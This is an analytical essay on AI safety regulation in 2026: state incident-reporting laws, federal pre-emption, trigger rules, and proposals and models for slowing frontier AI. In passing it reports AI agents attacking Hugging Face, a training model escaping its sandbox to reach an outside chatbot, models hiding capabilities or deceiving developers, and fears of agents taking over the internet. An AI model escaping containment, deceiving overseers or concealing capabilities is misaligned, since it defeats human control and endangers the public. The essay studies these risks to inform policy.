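The failure at least showed legislators what to change. In August OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Newsom ordered officials to draft tougher measures, including parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November a panel of four experts proposed cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and letting the state order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI,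 Anthropic releases*). The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

None of this was law by early December. The legislature has to pass a new statute to change what counts as an incident, whereas the NIH could revise its own guidelines and the members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten its limits by a vote. Arnold and Llerena therefore recommend giving an agency narrow authority to update the reporting rules. They also recommend that developers report regularly on unreleased models. They would require a minimum amount of testing, because a company could otherwise find less to report by looking less carefully.

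### New York, Illinois and the federal effort to override state laws

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to changes that brought it close to SB 53. The Act is due to take effect in January 2027. It will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and an office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which is the first to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Both laws define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's, so they share the gap that the Hugging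 Face break-in exposed there.

Federal politicians have tried several times to override, or "pre-empt", state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have penalised states for enforcing AI laws over the next ten years. That December, President Trump issued an order against state AI laws that made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026).

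By the end of November, none of these efforts had produced a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had replaced its algorithmic discrimination law with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. SB 53 remained in force.

Supporters of a single national standard argue that companies, especially small ones, can't easily follow 50 sets of rules. That is a reasonable concern about state laws on chatbots or hiring software, but a much weaker one about SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Differences between states can also be useful while nobody knows which rules work. Illinois will find out what compulsory audits cost and reveal, and California, which doesn't require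 them, can compare its own results.

Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan, a Democrat, began rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Under the rewritten version, states could quickly tighten their own rules after an incident. But only Congress could relax the national minimum if the danger proved smaller than feared, and Congress has struggled to pass any AI law.

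### Whether a trigger fires in time

Trigger rules appeal to people on both sides of the evidence dilemma because most of the burden falls on a company only if its models become dangerous. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Many of these frameworks contain such triggers, and SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Trigger rules depend on someone measuring the danger honestly and soon enough.

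The companies do most of the measuring themselves. Under SB 53, they also write both the risk thresholds and the safeguards that apply when a model reaches them. OpenAI rated a new coding model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for special safeguards at that level, such as measures against a model that deceives its developer. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without them, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI agreed that the model had reached the threshold but said that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not.

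A company can also rewrite the rule before it becomes inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause at certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

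Company triggers sometimes work. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks and that the company had paused some internal work with the model until it had stronger security (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI's models had already attacked Hugging Face in July.

Outside auditors would make the measurements more trustworthy, though a company that chooses and pays its auditor still has some influence over it. A METR employee told California's Senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The governor's panel suggested that the state could assign auditors and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence.

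Even an independent auditor may miss a capability that a model hides. One answer is to trigger safeguards when tests cannot rule out a danger, without waiting for proof of it. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This kind of trigger means that poor tests lead to more caution instead of less, and it gives companies that want to avoid the safeguards a reason to develop better tests. It will also produce more false alarms.

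If auditors measure a capability every six months, a model could cross the threshold the day after an audit and go undetected until the next one. If the government then needs another three months to act on the result, the total delay could reach 273 days. The table shows how much METR's measure of task length would grow in that time, and how much it would grow if auditors tested every 30 days and the government acted within 15 days.

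| Doubling time | Growth in 273 days | Growth in 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 131 days | 4.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 89 days | 8.4 times | 1.4 times |

With the slower schedule and an 89-day doubling time, legislators would have to set the trigger at less than an eighth of the dangerous level. If the measurements could also be wrong by a factor of 2.3, as ErnestScribbler estimated for METR's, legislators would have to set it at about a nineteenth. Many harmless models would set off a trigger that low. That would be tolerable if the trigger only required closer testing, but very expensive if it stopped a company from developing its models. Testing more often is probably cheaper than setting the trigger so low. A regulator could also revise the limit regularly, as with Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit.

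Some triggers have to work faster than any government can act. California's complaint alleges that on 20 September an OpenAI research model escaped its test environment during training and reached a chatbot outside the company. OpenAI's monitoring reportedly detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours until staff intervened. A rule could require such a run to stop automatically. A false alarm would then waste some of the developer's computing time and delay the run while staff checked what had happened.

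## What slowing frontier AI would gain and cost

A frontier slowdown is a deliberate limit on how fast frontier AI advances. Supporters usually call it "pacing the frontier". It would have far greater downsides than stopping a single training run, but it might also prevent far more harm. Apart from an outright ban, it is the most demanding kind of anticipatory regulation now proposed for AI. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible.

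### Four ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts how AI will develop, responded to the letter in August. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options for the US government.

| Option | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | Companies can stockpile data for later training |
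| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes while AI is still fairly weak |
| Delayed use in research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Monthly risk ceiling | Each company may cause less than a 1% existential risk per month | The ceiling relies on assessors' judgement |

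The project would use the pause as a stopgap, then introduce either the minimum shares or the nine-month delay, and adopt the risk ceiling once competent assessors were ready.

Companies would have to publish their safety research because a regulator could not easily tell it from research that makes models more powerful. A company that used the safety share to improve its own models would pay for the work and then have to give the results to its competitors. The nine-month delay would also postpone AI research by any model capable of sabotaging it or of giving its successor its own goals.

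The project prefers the risk ceiling because it rewards companies for making AI safer, not just for developing it more slowly. A company could stay below the ceiling by choosing a less efficient but safer design. But a government could use a risk ceiling to punish a company it disliked more easily than it could use a fixed share of computing power. Even a risk of 1% a month is enormous. The project points out that American aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

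The project is confident that an aggressive slowdown should begin roughly when AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. Its members' median forecasts for it range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to slow down aggressively now, but all support a moderate trial so that regulators can learn how to do it.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei (2026) endorsed the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. First, he said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, he thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

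Amodei thinks the pause that others proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He argues for a slowdown now because researchers can learn far more from today's models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

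He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law. It would require risk assessments, embedded evaluators, and tests by government agencies or licensed auditors, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. A trigger rule would block models that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety, but Amodei did not set the thresholds. Anthropic has voluntarily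 postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period.

These waiting periods might gain less time than Amodei wants. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated their effect using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In their results, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because companies could continue their research with their previous AI model, which was only slightly less capable. The calculation leaves out the capability thresholds, which could cause a much longer delay if a regulator set them low.

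Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, not one or two.

### Gan's model of a slowdown

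Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has worked out what a slowdown would have to achieve. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research to make its models more powerful, and safety research to make them less dangerous.

The model covers the period from the Automated Coder milestone until AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, defined here as humans irreversibly losing control of AI. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, which offered them only "for the sake of example", and Gan states that they are not estimates.

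AI is dangerous in two ways in this model. Running a model is a risk every month, because it gets more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Advancing to a stronger model is a separate risk, because nobody yet knows how the new one will behave. The danger in any month is

(*h* + *kv*) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the monthly danger of running the current model, *k* is the danger of each unit of progress, *v* is the speed of progress and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each time *S* rises by about 0.7, both dangers halve.

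A laboratory that slows down still takes every step to the final model, so it faces the same total danger from advancing. It also runs each model along the way for longer. Delay alone can therefore make a catastrophe more likely. Delay helps if safety researchers use the extra time to increase *S*.

Gan's regulator promises to keep the monthly danger at or below about 1.6% for each of three companies, and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months compared with full-speed development. The 12-month limit represents the lead over a foreign rival.

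Without any safety knowledge, the danger of running the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve it almost six times. If the laboratory put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the 18 months at full speed plus 12 months of delay. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the laboratory would need at least 34.4 months, and no policy could both meet the deadline and keep the danger within the ceiling.

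Gan then describes a policy that can work. The laboratory devotes the first year entirely to safety research, without improving its models. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year it has four times as much and can repeat the original course of development a year late, using 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%. It can devote the other 87.5% to safety.

The learn-first policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. If research is fully as productive as Gan assumes, the chance of catastrophe is 2% under this policy, compared with 75% at full speed. At 69% of that productivity, the risk is 8% under the policy and slightly above 75% at full speed.

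The policy reduces the value of the services customers receive over five years by 13%. They would receive nothing for the first 30 months, but the five-year loss is small because AI services would be worth so much more by the later years.

Gan assumes that the laboratory's computing power keeps growing throughout. A real company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for that growth, so this version of the policy would probably need government money. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares avoid that problem by reserving 70% of computing power for customers.

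### Why the productivity of safety research decides the result

The whole policy depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger from AI, which nobody has measured. Gan estimated it from another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that its risk ceiling could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treated this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause, which implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger.

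The regulator has to choose a policy before it knows the true productivity, so it must plan for the lowest value it cannot rule out.

| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for, as a share of Gan's figure | What it can promise | Five-year cost to customers | Chance of catastrophe at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | No policy can keep both promises | – | – |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown | – | – |
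| 69% | Both, with a full year of learning first | 13% | 8% |
| 100% | Both, with 7.5 months of learning first | 4.1% | 8% |

Better evidence about safety research would be valuable even if it did not improve the research. A regulator that could rule out values below Gan's figure could adopt a much cheaper policy than one that had to allow for 69%.

If safety research achieves nothing, some slowdowns do harm. In Gan's scenario, minimum shares of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and delaying the use of new models in research would raise it by 16.8 points, because both keep the laboratory running dangerous models for longer. A 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance by 4.7 points, because the first model is fairly safe and the laboratory's extra computing power then lets it pass through the dangerous stages faster. That result depends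 on Gan's assumption that rapid progress is no riskier per step than slow progress, which many supporters of a slowdown would dispute.

A risk ceiling limits the danger even if safety research goes poorly, but the delay grows to 25 months if the research is half as productive as Gan assumes and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A fixed pause ends on schedule whatever researchers have learned, so it may leave AI very dangerous.

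Gan's learn-first policy also requires safety researchers to learn things that still apply to later models. If half of their early knowledge were useless by the end, the policy would work only with more productive safety research than Gan assumes. The AI Futures Project would prefer to slow down late, when more capable AI can help with the research. But in Gan's scenario an early pause is usually better, because what researchers learn protects every later model. A late pause does noticeably better only if safety research becomes three times as productive along the way and half of the early knowledge is lost.

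The 75% figure matters less for whether the promises are possible. If full speed carried a risk of 25%, 10% or 5% instead, and the ceiling fell in proportion, the 57% and 69% limits would stay the same, but reducing the risk would be worth less.

### Whether China would overtake the United States

President Trump's main objection to a slowdown is that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). US House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposes a moratorium because he thinks China would pull ahead.

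The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese developers make much of their progress by training on the output of American models and using American discoveries, so a slowdown in the United States would also slow China. American companies could speed up again if China came close to taking the lead, but American officials would need to know how advanced China's unreleased models were.

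Gan's 12-month deadline relies on the same estimate. If the United States could accept a delay of only four months, a laboratory would have 22 months instead of 30 to make its final model safe. The minimum productivity that any policy needed would rise from 57% to 78% of Gan's figure. A domestic slowdown would be much harder to justify as a way to meet Gan's ceiling.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that countries gain little by giving up safety rules to win the AI race. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country may take permanent risks for a lead that soon disappears. If every country gives up safety rules to get ahead, all of them become less safe.

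A shrinking gap is also a reason to fear slowing down, because the leader has less time to spare. Abiri's argument is most convincing if the main danger is that nobody can control advanced AI, since it would then matter little which country built it first, and weaker if the main danger is a hostile government using AI that works as intended. Amodei worries about both, and would combine a slowdown with limits on China's access to advanced chips and stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The AI Futures Project adds that American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so if they raced to build superhuman AI now, China might steal it almost at once.

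Some extra safety research would not require a slowdown. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers taking the computing power from customers instead of from capability research, so that every new capability still arrives on its original date. If customers gave up 11.5% of the services they would receive during the 18 months, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. This avoids the race objection but leaves much more risk than the learn-first policy.

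### Delayed benefits

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, patients who could have been cured would die during a long delay. Gan measures the services that customers lose but does not compare their value with the reduction in risk.

On Jones's assumptions about medical advances, a one-year delay loses as many lives as raising the risk of extinction by half a percentage point. At 69% productivity, Gan's learn-first policy removes about 94% of the cumulative danger. By this rough comparison, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if the catastrophe would kill everyone and the full-speed risk of extinction was above about 0.5%.

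In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI specialists' median estimate was well above that threshold, while the median from forecasters with good track records was slightly below it. The calculation overstates the case for delay if safety research turns out to be much less productive than Gan assumes.

### Whether the leading companies would benefit

According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", meaning established companies want rules that would hold back newer rivals. Sacks also suspects the companies fear being sued after a damaging cyberattack. He says any company frightened by its own models is free to slow down without the government's permission.

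Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller companies, which partly addresses the first charge. But a company that caught up with the leaders would then face the same auditors and waiting periods, with less money to pay for them. A licence that only a few companies could afford would protect the leaders, but the AI Futures Project's plan to make companies publish their safety research would help newer rivals.

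Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone, as Anthropic has done to a small extent. However, that company bears all the losses from slowing down, while a less careful competitor can still cause the catastrophe. Amodei says some agreements between companies to slow down together would be legally difficult without government support. The danger could also be real even if AI companies have a selfish motive for warning about it. Tobacco companies had a financial reason to deny the risks of smoking, and AI companies may have one to exaggerate how powerful their systems are, so governments need evidence that does not come only from the companies.

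### Whether anyone could check

Outsiders cannot measure Anthropic's own delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule for its next model or can confirm when training begins. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from its 14-day wait. The post notes that the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences, so the delay is probably real.

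Embedded evaluators could check schedules and inspect how a company uses its computers. Gan cites research suggesting that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Auditors could therefore enforce a pause, or a minimum share of computing for customers, more easily than a ceiling on existential risk. No instrument measures that risk, and companies would press the assessors for low estimates.

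An international agreement would be much harder to verify, because a government could hide a data centre. The AI Futures Project recommends developing equipment that monitors the data moving between chips. It also warns that countries would accumulate unused computing power during an agreement, which could cause a burst of progress if the agreement collapsed.

### Where governments stood by December 2026

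Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's first essay. He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising the alarm but allowed that the government could add guardrails. A day later he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. But Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, said that Amodei's proposed safeguards could be a model for other companies, according to The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’*.

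On 29 September six technology executives, including Amodei, signed Trump's White House accord. Under it, companies are meant to monitor their models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the safeguards, and appoint a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the accord's measures limits the speed of development.

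Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further than Amodei by proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

Britain has taken a position between these. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", which the Prime Minister's Office says would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Those measures could help verify a slowdown but would not impose one.

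China has announced more AI regulation but has not committed to slower development. On 3 November its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. The same month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. But the *Global Times*, a party-owned newspaper, attacked Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, in a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That reaction is unsurprising, because Amodei was asking China to cooperate on safety while supporting chip controls to keep it behind.

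The two governments have at least begun to exchange information. During President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Each country would learn about the other's accidents from the hotline only after they had happened.
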